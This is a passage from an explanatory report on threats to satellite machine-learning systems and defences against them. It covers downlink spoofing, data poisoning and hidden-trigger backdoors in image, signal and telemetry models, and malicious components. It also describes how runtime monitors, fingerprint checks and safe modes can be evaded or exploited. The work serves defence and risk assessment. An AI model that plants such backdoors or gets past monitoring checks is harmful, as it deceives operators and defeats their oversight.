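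As with other attacks on individual pixels, the attacker would first have to break into the data chain. Hartnett and colleagues doubt that an intruder with such access to a military network would bother with this attack, since more destructive options would be available. But a few false descriptions may go unnoticed for longer than deleted files or a disabled server. The intruder could also use the same access to corrupt the model itself, so that it fails only when a chosen pattern appears.

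## False data, corrupted models and compromised components

An attacker can also falsify a recorded image on its way to the ground. With the same access, or access at an earlier stage, the attacker can corrupt the model that interprets the image or compromise a component of the satellite.

### False fires in a satellite feed

NASA runs a service that maps forest fires from satellite images and sends alerts to users in more than 160 countries. Some of the images come from satellites that broadcast without encryption so scientists anywhere can receive them with their own antennas. The broadcasts also lack authentication, so nothing in the signal proves that the data are genuine. In *Firefly* (2023), Salkield, Köhler and colleagues examined what an attacker near a ground station could do by "overshadowing" such a satellite, which means drowning out its signal with a stronger one that carries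 altered images.

The team altered some of the infrared readings in archived images of California from 2015, when fires were burning there, and ran the images through a copy of NASA's processing software. In one test, the software reported fires where there were none. In another, it missed all the real fires. Because one station's data go to many users, a single attack could mislead all of them.

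Hiding fires was much easier than inventing them. The software classifies a hot spot as a fire only if it passes several checks, such as being hotter than its surroundings and not lying in water. To hide a fire, the attacker only has to even out the infrared readings, which is simple enough to do in real time. The team also found that badly formed data crashed the software and caused it to lose the images it was processing.

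In these tests, the team put the altered data straight into the software without transmitting anything. In *Satellite Spoofing from A to Z*, Salkield, Szakály and colleagues then studied radio transmission, using antenna measurements and simulations. They concluded that an attacker 1 km from the receiver could overshadow the signals of nearly all the satellite systems they examined, with equipment costing about $2,000 or less.

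As with downlink jamming, an attacker close to the receiver can make up for the dish's low sensitivity towards the ground. If a satellite 700 km away and an attacker 1 km away send the same power towards the dish, the attacker's signal arrives 490,000 times stronger (57 dB). Even if the dish is 30 dB less sensitive in the attacker's direction, it receives the attacker's signal about 490 times more strongly. From 50 km away, the attacker's advantage shrinks to 23 dB, which is too small to overcome the 30 dB reduction. A dish that follows a low satellite is harder to attack because its sensitivity towards any one spot keeps changing during the pass.

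The power an attacker needs also depends on the modulation. The satellite's own signal still arrives during the attack, so the false signal must be strong enough that the real one cannot turn one false symbol into another. With binary phase-shift keying, whose two symbols are far apart, a false signal about as strong as the real one is enough if there is little noise. A format with 256 closely spaced symbols requires about 450 times the power of the satellite's signal. Error-correcting codes help the attacker because they also repair mistakes in the false message.

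An attacker who transmits this close to a ground station risks being caught by its guards or located by anyone with a direction finder. Military reconnaissance links are also normally encrypted. Civilian and commercial data are more exposed, but armed forces and independent analysts also use them, including to follow events in conflict areas.

### Cryptographic authentication and transmitter fingerprints

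In cryptographic authentication, the satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each message, and the ground station checks that the tag matches the message. An attacker who replaces a file can calculate a matching checksum, but not a matching tag without the key. With a 128-bit tag, a blind guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. Digital signatures can authenticate data that stays public, because anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can create one.

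Operators have had reasons to leave out authentication. Fast cryptographic hardware is expensive, uses power and must keep working under radiation. Salkield and colleagues add that a single corrupted bit in a key could make a healthy satellite's data unusable. Satellites can also remain in service after their cryptography is no longer secure, and the master keys of two satellites have leaked. Operators usually cannot add authentication to a satellite after launch.

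Transmitter fingerprinting is attractive for such satellites because it needs new equipment only on the ground. In *OrbID*, Solenthaler, Smailes and Strohmeier (2025) trained a fingerprinting model on signals drawn from almost nine million packets they had collected from a commercial satellite network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.98 at separating real signals from copies replayed through an ordinary programmable radio, but only 0.53 at telling the network's satellites apart.

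Smailes and colleagues attacked another fingerprinting system in their hardware test on Iridium signals. They measured some results by the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the system accepts false messages as often as it rejects genuine ones. A rate of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Result | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak jamming designed to disrupt the fingerprint | The system rejected half the genuine messages at about −30 dB | Knowledge of the model, or a good imitation of it |
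| Replaying messages while disguising the attacker's radio | The equal error rate rose from 26 to 40 per cent in good radio conditions and hardly changed in poor ones | Recorded messages and a model trained on the attacker's own radio |
| Gradually replacing the stored fingerprint | The system came to accept a different transmitter | Knowledge of the model and a way to insert messages |

At −30 dB, the jamming had a thousandth of the satellite signal's power. Ordinary noise needs about half the signal's power to do the same damage. If a ground station discards every message that fails the fingerprint check, an attacker can exploit the check to cut off the data with little power.

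The third attack works because the system updates its stored example as a transmitter's signal slowly changes. Each false message was close enough to the last one to be accepted, much as a slow drift in false GPS signals can get past a Kalman filter. Making the system accept both the attacker's transmitter and the real one was harder, and failed at strict settings. Smailes and colleagues suggest that staff could decide when to update the examples, so that incoming messages cannot trigger an update.

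They also trained a detector specifically to recognise replayed messages. Its equal error rate was about 0.4 per cent against the type of radio it had trained on, even when the team swapped in different units. Against an unfamiliar type it was 15.9 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for the original system. A ground station would wrongly reject about 40 of every 10,000 genuine messages at the 0.4 per cent rate and 1,590 at the 15.9 per cent rate. Fingerprinting is therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to deciding which data to keep. Sound cryptography is much stronger protection where a satellite has it.

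Two distant ground stations can also compare the files they receive from the same broadcast, which will differ if an attacker overshadows the signal at only one of them. They can check whether the signal's arrival times fit the satellite's known orbit. None of these methods helps when the real satellite sends false data.

### Delaying images with legitimate orders

An attacker may be able to keep an image from an analyst without falsifying anything. Some commercial operators run both a survey fleet that photographs everything it passes over and higher-resolution satellites that customers can point at a chosen place. If the two share ground stations, images from urgent orders are downloaded first and the survey images wait in orbit. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Infiltrating the Sky*, asked whether a customer could hold back a particular survey image by placing urgent orders timed to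 occupy the antennas.

Their simulation assumed images of 200 megabytes and a downlink of 160 megabits per second. Each image therefore takes ten seconds to send, so an eight-minute pass can deliver 48. The satellite began with 500 images in its queue, more than ten passes could deliver, and every pass it lost pushed the target image further back. The other inputs were a real fleet's orbits and image records from January 2024.

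When the attacker knew the queue and the data rate exactly, about 80 per cent of attempts delayed the chosen images by 24 hours. The success rate fell when the team added realistic errors to the attacker's estimates, although targeting a few extra images on either side of the chosen ones partly offset this. It also fell when fewer high-priority satellites were available. The standard simulation used 50 high-priority satellites to represent future growth, while the operator had 21 at the time.

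Wang and colleagues also simulated filling the satellite's storage until it discarded the image of the target. This attack worked more often with larger images, but larger images also overflowed the storage more often without any attack.

A day's delay hardly matters for a map of farmland, but it makes a picture of a mobile missile launcher nearly useless. To the customer, the delay would look like ordinary congestion. But the attacker has to pay for the orders and leaves a record of them with the operator. The operator could also raise the priority of images that have waited a long time, or send images in an order that outsiders cannot predict.

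### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts a model through its training data or updates. In the simplest form, called label flipping, an attacker gives some training images the wrong label, such as "truck" for a missile launcher. This makes the model less accurate, which engineers can notice when they test it.

A backdoor is more selective. The attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, but still handles ordinary images correctly. If f is the poisoned model, x an image and T the trigger, then

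f(x) = the correct label

f(x + T) = the attacker's label

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model, whereas an adversarial example exploits one the model already has. The attacker can therefore choose a simple trigger for the backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because even 10,000 test images will not expose it if none of them contains the trigger.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests of backdoors on two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The backdoors succeeded 96.7 to 100 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

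Researchers have done the same with satellite images. An early experiment pasted a white square, 25 pixels wide, onto some of the training images, which anyone checking them could see. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, hid the trigger by blending a second picture faintly into the first. They split both pictures into a smooth part, with the broad areas of light and dark, and a detailed part with the edges and textures. Then they mixed only the smooth parts:

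a′ = (1 − α) × a + α × t

The attack poisons an image by blending the smooth part of a trigger picture into the smooth part of the original, at an adjustable strength. It keeps the original's sharp detail, so the poisoned image looks almost unchanged. Each poisoned image carried the label of the next category in the list. The attack had a high success rate on four public datasets, both for models that label a whole scene and for models that label every pixel.

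To use the hidden trigger, an attacker has to blend it into both the training images and the images the model analyses later, and so needs access to the data chain twice. A visible object placed in the scene would avoid the second break-in. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes driving research in which a sticker made a poisoned model read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 km/h. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a 25-pixel square would be 7.5 m wide, about the size of a large tarpaulin. That is far more practical than a printed adversarial pattern the size of a football field, but the satellite-image experiments added their triggers by computer and did not photograph real objects from orbit.

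Object detectors seem harder to poison than models that label whole images. According to *BadDet+* (2026), existing methods could make objects vanish from a detector's output only if the attacker controlled the training process as well as the data. Poisoned data alone could change an object's label in some detectors, though one method required poisoning rates above 50 per cent. Someone who slips a few pictures into a public dataset is therefore unlikely to make missile launchers disappear from a detector's output, but a contractor who trains and delivers the model has a better chance.

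Models that sort radio signals can carry backdoors too. In the simulations in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), poisoning 5 per cent of the training data let the attack succeed about 95 per cent of the time when the signal was 8 dB above the noise, and above 92 per cent even when it was 8 dB below. The success rate fell much less than it did when Sandler and colleagues added noise to a universal perturbation designed for an untampered model.

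*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a public European Space Agency competition to find backdoors in models that forecast telemetry, the readings a satellite sends about its own condition. The organisers trained one clean model on 14 years of real data from three channels, then made 45 poisoned versions, each with a different trigger. When its trigger appeared in recent readings, a poisoned model repeated that pattern in its forecast. Without the trigger, it behaved almost exactly like the clean model. Kotowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such a forecast could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode, a protective shutdown of most functions.

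The organisers had to poison only one-thirtieth of the original dataset. That fraction slightly understates the difficulty of the attack, because they inserted the triggers by retraining the clean model on a small extract in which half the data was poisoned.

More than 200 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers. They had the clean model for comparison, and they knew that every other model contained one trigger, how long it was and roughly how the model would react. An engineer checking a real update may have none of this. Odd behaviour can also have innocent causes, such as an unusual manoeuvre or a new command sequence, so even when a trigger has been correctly reconstructed, an expert must judge whether somebody planted it.

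### A supplier's component that sends false readings

Satellite builders buy many components from outside suppliers, often without seeing the source code. Vanlyssel and colleagues demonstrated a malicious component in NASA's simulator. It passed the integration tests and ran harmlessly for some time, then shut off the star tracker and sent false readings in its place. The ground software displayed these readings as genuine. The substitution did not show up in its logs either, because they record the data that reaches the ground but not which component produced it.

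The false readings passed because they had the right format and timing, and the satellite's internal network did not check their source. Authenticating the downlink would not have helped, since the satellite would have put a valid authentication tag on the false readings.

If ground software relies on the false reading to place a picture on the map, even a small error can shift the picture by hundreds of metres, so an analyst looking at the coordinates of a missile site could see an empty field. Over land, the software can catch the error by matching roads and coastlines with a map. Open sea has no such features to match, so a ship there would appear in the wrong place.

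The demonstration covered one sensor in a simulator, with no flight hardware. Vanlyssel and colleagues did not calculate how large an error would produce a particular effect. They also assumed an attacker who knows the satellite's internal messages in detail and either works at the supplier or intercepts the part in transit. They know of no publicly confirmed case of such an attack in orbit. The precedent they cite is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

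Builders could require every internal message to carry proof of its sender, and could limit which messages each component may send. The satellite or its controllers can also compare sensors. If the gyroscopes measure a turn and the star tracker detects none, one of them is wrong. But many small satellites have only one star tracker and little spare computing power. A component that can forge one sensor's messages may also be able to forge another's.

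### Radiation damage and deliberate faults

Radiation can corrupt a model even without an enemy attack. A charged particle passing through a memory chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an error called a single-event upset. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) gives typical upset rates for different orbits. The last column below lists the corresponding rates for a 10-megabyte model, which has 80 million bits.

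| Environment | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One in 25 days |
| Geostationary orbit, solar minimum | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | One in 2.7 days |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10⁻² | 800,000 a day |

Actual rates vary with the chip, and an extreme event would not stay at its peak all day. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. According to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026), the commercial hardware in small satellites typically lacks this protection. In densely packed chips, one particle can also flip several neighbouring bits at once.

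The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it is. A common format stores each model parameter in 32 bits. If a parameter is 0.5, flipping the least significant bit changes it by 0.00000006, which makes no difference. Flipping the most significant bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every result that depends on it. Models that store parameters as small whole numbers avoid such extremes.

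Many bit flips do no harm. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a chip running a small neural network in an intense neutron beam. A bit in the network's memory flipped about every 46 seconds, but the task used only 3.9 per cent of that memory, so a flip that could matter came about every 20 minutes. Neural networks also have some built-in redundancy. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) proposes to build on this by exposing the model to simulated faults during training, which could reduce the need for heavy hardware protection.

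When a bit flip does matter, the computer may detect the error and stop, or carry on and produce a wrong answer. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of a model that looks for anomalies in satellites, calls the second outcome silent data corruption. To a user on the ground, it looks the same as a successful attack.

Engineers can often tell radiation damage from a poisoned model afterwards. Radiation changes the stored file, so its checksum no longer matches, and loading a clean copy solves the problem. A poisoned model was already corrupt when engineers approved it, so its checksum matches and reloading it restores the backdoor. Radiation errors also become more frequent during solar storms, while a backdoor responds to its trigger regardless of solar activity. An attacker could therefore trigger a backdoor during a storm, when controllers expect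 errors and may not look for another cause.

Attackers could also cause hardware faults deliberately. Shigol and colleagues mention lasers and voltage glitches as ways to produce controlled errors in a chip. These methods normally require someone to be next to the hardware, so they are mainly a concern before launch.

### Where the risk scores come from

Shigol and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, have tried to rank such threats. Their 2026 assessment looks at five uses of machine learning, each taken from a published study:

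- choosing channels to avoid jamming in low orbit, in the simulated network of Cao and colleagues
- shaping the beams of a geostationary satellite
- allocating frequencies on board
- detecting abnormal signal traffic from the ground
- detecting faults from a satellite's telemetry

For each use, they scored possible attacks and examined the five with the highest scores. Poisoning ranked highest. Its most common form appeared in four of the five uses and averaged 8.42. The most common form of evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the input to a finished model, appeared in two and averaged 7.99.

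A score of 8.42 combines success rates from published experiments with weights for how easily an attacker could reach the system. It does not mean that 84 per cent of attacks succeed, or that anyone has attempted one. Shigol and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and describe them as heuristic. The weights are 0.7 for a model on the ground and 0.1 for one in the satellite's central systems; 1.0 for low orbit and 0.7 for geostationary orbit; and 0.8 for a private operator and 0.2 for a government.

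They tested the ranking by changing the weights for different orbits, and attacks on integrity such as poisoning still came first. This makes the ranking more credible but does not test the other judgements behind it. For example, the central systems have a weight of 0.1 because they are isolated in flight, but Vanlyssel and colleagues' hostile component was already inside before launch. The gap between 8.42 and 7.99 is also small, and the two averages cover different sets of uses.

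None of the five uses involves recognising objects in images, and for that task the evidence suggests the opposite. *BadDet+* reports that hiding an object by poisoning the data alone was difficult, whereas Du and colleagues lowered a detector's scores with a printed sheet. The assessment is most useful as a list of where to look first, and it found that all five uses need better protection for retraining data.

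### Retraining in orbit

Retraining keeps a model up to date, but every round gives an attacker another chance to poison it. Kotowski and colleagues point out that false data could enter by radio, in transit or on a server. False images injected by overshadowing a downlink, as in *Firefly*, could therefore do lasting damage if they ended up in a training set.

Retraining a model on the satellite makes it more vulnerable to bad data, because people on the ground may never see what it learned from. The training sets also tend to be small, which leaves less good data to outweigh the bad. The CubeSat that learned to find the Moon trained on only 40 labelled images, so two bad labels would have made up 5 per cent of the set, the same share as in the radio-signal backdoor, though two might not have been enough to corrupt the model.

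Shigol and colleagues recommend checking the source of all training data, filtering out anomalies, and keeping earlier versions of the model so operators can restore one. A satellite could also run the old and new models on the same images and reject the new one if its answers were much worse. This would catch crude poisoning but miss a backdoor, because the two models would agree until the trigger appeared.

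People have a better chance of finding a trigger if the satellite sends down the images it trained on. Forty images of 100 kilobytes each would take about five minutes to send at 100 kilobits per second, which fits into a single pass. Ten thousand would take 22 hours of contact time, so the operator would have to download only a sample and might miss the poisoned images.

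## Redundancy, fallback and testing

Most published attacks deceive one model, one sensor or one receiver. An army searching for a missile launcher usually has several sources, so an attacker who fools a radar satellite may also have to fool the camera that passes over an hour later. The extra sources help the army more if they fail independently of one another.

### When three sensors miss the same launcher

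Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one result. Suppose an optical, a radar and an infrared satellite each miss 10 per cent of launchers. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given launcher is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

In a common-cause failure, one event or weakness makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all three at once. That cause alone hides 1 per cent of launchers from every sensor. The remaining misses, 9 per cent for each sensor, are still independent, so the chance that all three miss is

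0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

About 1.1 per cent of launchers now escape detection, nearly 11 times as many as before. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would lower this only to 1.01 per cent, whereas halving the share of common-cause misses would lower it to about 0.6 per cent.

The result also depends on how many sensors must agree before the system raises an alert. The table uses the earlier search of 10,000 image tiles, ten of which contain a launcher. Each sensor independently misses 10 per cent of launchers and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty tiles.

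| Sensors that must report a launcher | Average launchers found | Average false alarms | Sensors to defeat to hide a launcher | Sensors to deceive to fake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9.99 | 297 | 3 | 1 |
| At least two | 9.72 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 7.29 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 |

Requiring two sensors to agree works well here, because a single sensor would give about 100 false alarms. But a good decoy, with a metal coating and a heater, can deceive all three sensors at once.

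Repeated passes help most against errors that change from one pass to the next, such as those caused by cloud or an awkward viewing angle. They also help against attacks that the adversary has to repeat each time, such as fitting false radar echoes to a satellite's exact path. They help much less against a camouflage net, which hides a launcher equally well on every pass.

A large constellation provides more passes and more routes around a jammed link. But if every satellite uses the same recognition model, a pattern that fools one can fool them all, and a poisoned update can reach the whole fleet. An operator could keep some satellites on an older version, though their results would be slightly worse.

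### Shared data, clocks and suppliers

Models from different companies can share weaknesses if they were trained on the same public images. If those images include few vehicles in snow, the backup model may fail in snow just as the main one does. Different models also often draw similar boundaries between categories, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. An input designed to fool the main model may therefore also fool the backup.

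If false GPS signals make the clocks of two satellites wrong by the same amount, and the satellites fly in the same direction, their images will shift on the map by about the same amount. Software that compares only those two images will find that they match, even though both are in the wrong place.

A shared supplier is a risk because the same hostile component could be in several satellites. An army that buys pictures from three companies may not know that all three use the same star tracker or rent the same ground station. Buying different parts and training models on different data costs more, and it is hard to tell how much more independent the systems are without counting how often they miss the same target.

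### Monitors, fallback rules and safe modes

A runtime monitor is software that checks a model while it is working. Shigol and colleagues suggest using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal data and rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt data is a warning. They also suggest running the same data through copies of the model on the satellite and on the ground. A mismatch could reveal radiation damage or tampering during transmission to the ground, but not a backdoor present in both copies.

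When the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler program can take over. Shigol and colleagues recommend fixed rules for essential functions such as managing power and routing data. A reconnaissance satellite could go back to photographing a preset list of places and sending down full images. This is slower but does not depend on the model. It is also predictable, so an adversary who knows the list and can trigger the fallback knows which places the satellite will not photograph.

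False alarms can make a good monitor unusable. If it checks the model once a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will give nearly nine a day. If each one shuts the satellite down for an hour, the satellite loses more than a third of its working time. With one real attack a year, operators would see about 3,150 false alarms for each real one. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove most random errors and add only two seconds' delay. This would not help when the cause persists, as when the satellite flies over terrain that is new to the monitor.

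A satellite's safe mode can also serve an attacker. According to *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), a page in SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and countermeasures, adversaries may trigger protective responses with false sensor readings or by bringing another spacecraft close, and some safe modes reduce security protections. SPARTA recommends a separate "cyber-safe mode", in which the satellite runs trusted software from protected memory and keeps authentication and encryption switched on. Designers should also check whether an adversary would gain by triggering each automatic response. A satellite in cyber-safe mode is harder to take over but takes no pictures, so an adversary might trigger that mode to gain an hour to move a launcher.

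### People as a check on the model

A human reviewer can be treated as another sensor. If the model and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of launchers independently, and the reviewer examines every image, together they miss 1 per cent. But reviewers tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer on half the images without looking at them, the miss rate rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5 per cent. If the reviewer sees only the model's alerts, the miss rate stays at 10 per cent, because nobody checks the images in which the model found nothing.

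Some systems send people only the cases in which the model's confidence is low. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that worked this way. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that somebody had altered to evade it, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring. People had a chance to catch these because the detector had flagged them. Sending people only low-confidence cases would not have exposed the errors of the experimental US Air Force missile detector, whose confidence was high even when it was usually wrong.

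Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, since a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred may dismiss a real alert too. An armed force could measure both errors by slipping images with known answers into the queue, as airports do with pictures of weapons on X-ray screens. It could also have people check a random sample of the images that raised no alert. In the 10,000-tile search, a 1 per cent sample would have only a 1 per cent chance of including the one launcher that the model missed, so sampling can estimate the miss rate over many days but cannot be relied on to find a particular launcher. Checks of any kind are harder to fit in when a decision has to be made in minutes, as in missile warning.

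### Learned detection of cyberattacks

Ground controllers may hear from a low-orbit satellite only once every couple of hours, so a report of an attack can arrive too late, as a speaker quoted by SIGNAL Media pointed out. This delay is the main argument for putting an intrusion detector on the satellite. But few operators publish records of attacks, and without examples it is hard to train a detector or test how well it works.

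*Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems* (Stein, Francia and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a testbed that combined real sensor readings, simulated orbits and radio links between two satellite nodes and a ground station. The data cover normal operation and six kinds of attack, including jamming, spoofing and replaying old messages. Each observation has 31 measurements covering hardware (such as current and magnetic field), orbit (such as altitude and speed) and radio (such as signal strength and error rates).

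The team compared several detectors. One used a separate small network for each group of measurements and combined the results. Another was a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other, and took eight consecutive observations as input. The team scored the detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven classes, so that rare attacks counted as much as common ones. In the main test, where the detectors were trained on data from both satellites, the transformer scored highest, at 85.6 per cent.

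The team then trained each detector on one satellite and tested it on the other. The table gives the macro F1 scores in per cent.

| Detector | Both satellites in training | Trained on 1, tested on 2 | Trained on 2, tested on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, eight observations | 85.6 | 76.5 | 90.1 |
| Separate networks, eight observations | 75.7 | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| Random forest (many decision trees), one observation | 76.1 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
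| One plain network, one observation | 76.5 | 78.9 | 22.3 |

The main test was a poor guide to how a detector would do on a new satellite. The plain network and the separate networks scored almost the same in the main test, but on satellite 1 the plain network scored only 22.3 per cent and the separate networks 85.9 per cent. The transformer came first on one unseen satellite and was the worst of these four on the other. Some scores were higher on the unseen satellite, but the test data differed, so this does not mean that unseen satellites are easier. These results would have given an operator little basis for choosing a detector for a satellite not yet launched, and two nodes from one testbed are a small sample.

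How researchers divide their data matters almost as much. Consecutive observations from the same attack look alike, so splitting them at random between training and test data means testing a detector on observations much like those it was trained on. When Stein and colleagues split their data this way, the transformer's score for single observations rose from 82.1 to 92.3 per cent, although it had not become better at recognising new attacks. High scores for other detectors deserve the same suspicion unless all the observations from each attack were kept together, in either the training data or the test data.

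The detector also had less redundancy than its three groups of measurements suggest. The transformer scored 82.4 per cent with radio data alone, but only 9.4 per cent with hardware data alone and 7.0 per cent with orbital data alone. An attacker who could make the radio readings look normal would therefore leave it with little useful data. The testbed data also include eavesdropping as an attack to recognise. Someone who only listens leaves no trace in a satellite's own readings, so a detector that recognises eavesdropping is probably responding to an artefact of the testbed.

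### Detectors for CubeSats

*Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib, 2026) reports that a CubeSat has between 2 and 8 watts of power and that its microcontroller often has little capacity to spare. An intrusion detector that drew half a watt would use a quarter of the power on a 2-watt CubeSat. Engineers can shrink a model by removing connections or by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts its size to a quarter but can lower its accuracy.

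These small models usually don't learn after launch, but the satellite's normal behaviour changes as its parts age. Replacing the model is slow over the 9.6-kilobit-per-second links that many CubeSats have used. A 10-megabyte model would take 2.3 hours of contact time to upload, and a version a quarter of the size would take about 35 minutes, which is still several passes.

Fayyaz and colleagues found only one intrusion detector built for operational use on a CubeSat. Its F1 score ranged from 87.66 to 99.59 per cent, depending on the attack, but its training data came from drones. Its builders tested it on an engineering model and planned to launch it in late 2024, but no public information confirms that it flew. There is little published research on how such a detector would affect a CubeSat that is also taking and transmitting images.

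Other detectors have reached orbit. The Aerospace Corporation has run one called SpaceCOP on its Slingshot-1 CubeSat since 2022, according to ABI Research's *The Future of Cyber Resilience in Orbit*, which praises its "remarkable effectiveness" against simulated attacks but gives no detection rate. Via Satellite's *Deloitte Launches Cyber Defense Payload for Satellites* (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte launched a satellite in March 2025 and carried out simulated cyberattacks on it. The satellite's detector is behind a one-way link, so it can monitor the other systems on board without being visible to an intruder. On the ground, a machine-learning system called DARS monitors the telemetry of several US weather satellites and has given their operators early warning of irregular behaviour, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace's SPARTEND Integrates Space-Cyber Threat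 Knowledge with Autonomous Detection*. Irregular behaviour is usually caused by a fault, so these warnings are little evidence that DARS can detect attacks.

An intrusion detector that uses machine learning can itself be attacked. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes an attacker poisoning the detector's training data so that it later fails to detect the intrusion. The corporation gives this a higher notional risk score than it gives to poisoning a satellite's models in general.

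### What adversarial training and certificates guarantee

Adversarial training shows a model altered images together with their correct labels. For each training image x with label y, software looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that causes the greatest error L. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε

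If the search for δ has ten steps and each takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about 11 times as long. The model usually becomes harder to fool with the kind of changes it was trained on, but less accurate on unaltered images. This resistance isn't guaranteed, because the search may miss the worst change and an attacker may use a different kind.

Many defences have looked effective until somebody attacked them properly. NIST cites one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences. The second team argued that researchers should design a new attack for each new defence instead of trying only well-known ones. That advice applies to the detector for altered spacecraft images, which its designers trained and tested on one type of attack.

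Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation σ and the model gives the same answer on a share p of the copies, that answer cannot change as long as the total alteration to the image stays below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The total alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99 per cent, then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

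The roof patch tested in Australia would cover about 11 pixels of a sharp satellite image, or 33 values at three colours per pixel. If nothing else in the image changed, the guarantee would hold as long as each value moved by no more than about 0.58/√33, or 10 per cent of the full range. A printed sheet on a car roof can easily change the colours by more than that, and a net, a coat of paint or a patch of laser glare would also far exceed the limit.

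The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the model mistakes a decoy for a launcher, it will keep making that mistake when someone alters the image slightly. The certificate is also based on a limited number of noisy copies of the image, so there is a small, known chance that it is wrong. Running the model thousands of times per image is a heavy computing load for a satellite.

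Formal verification uses logic, rather than random sampling, to prove that no input within a set range changes a model's answer. It takes a lot of computation and works mainly on small networks with certain kinds of operation, so it could suit a simple fallback controller better than a large recognition model. NIST concludes that making models resist attack without losing accuracy is still an open problem.

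### SABER, NIST and SPARTA

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called SABER to test how well military AI withstands attacks by adversaries. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers had tested such attacks mostly under well-controlled conditions and not in operational settings, so the risks to systems on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is to build a red team to play the adversary and attack AI systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

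SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that an attacker could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the links. SABER therefore combines physical, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks. The team will receive different amounts of information about the target system, to find out how much inside knowledge matters. One bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, since the ground vehicle has cameras and lidar and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would have to consider effects on several sensors.

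After four months of planning, the team is to spend about nine months on ground vehicles and nine on drones. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May that includes field tests, and HigherGov (2026) lists another that runs until the end of January 2028. Full results are therefore unlikely before 2028. SABER does not cover satellites, though its methods could be useful for them.

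NIST's taxonomy and SPARTA help testers decide what to try, but following them doesn't establish how often an operator's own system would fail. NIST sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals and knowledge, and lists known defences and their weaknesses. SPARTA covers spacecraft specifically. Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T launches Aerospace SPARTA framework* (2026) reports that SPARTA's developers attacked space systems in 2025 to find out what signs an intruder would leave, and in March 2026 published a ranking of countermeasures by effectiveness, feasibility and cost.

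### What a convincing test from orbit would need

Shigol and colleagues call for hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which flight computers and sensors receive simulated attacks on the ground. This is a sensible step before a test in orbit, since a mistake on the ground does less damage. But these tests would not show whether a net, a decoy or a printed pattern works from 500 km away.

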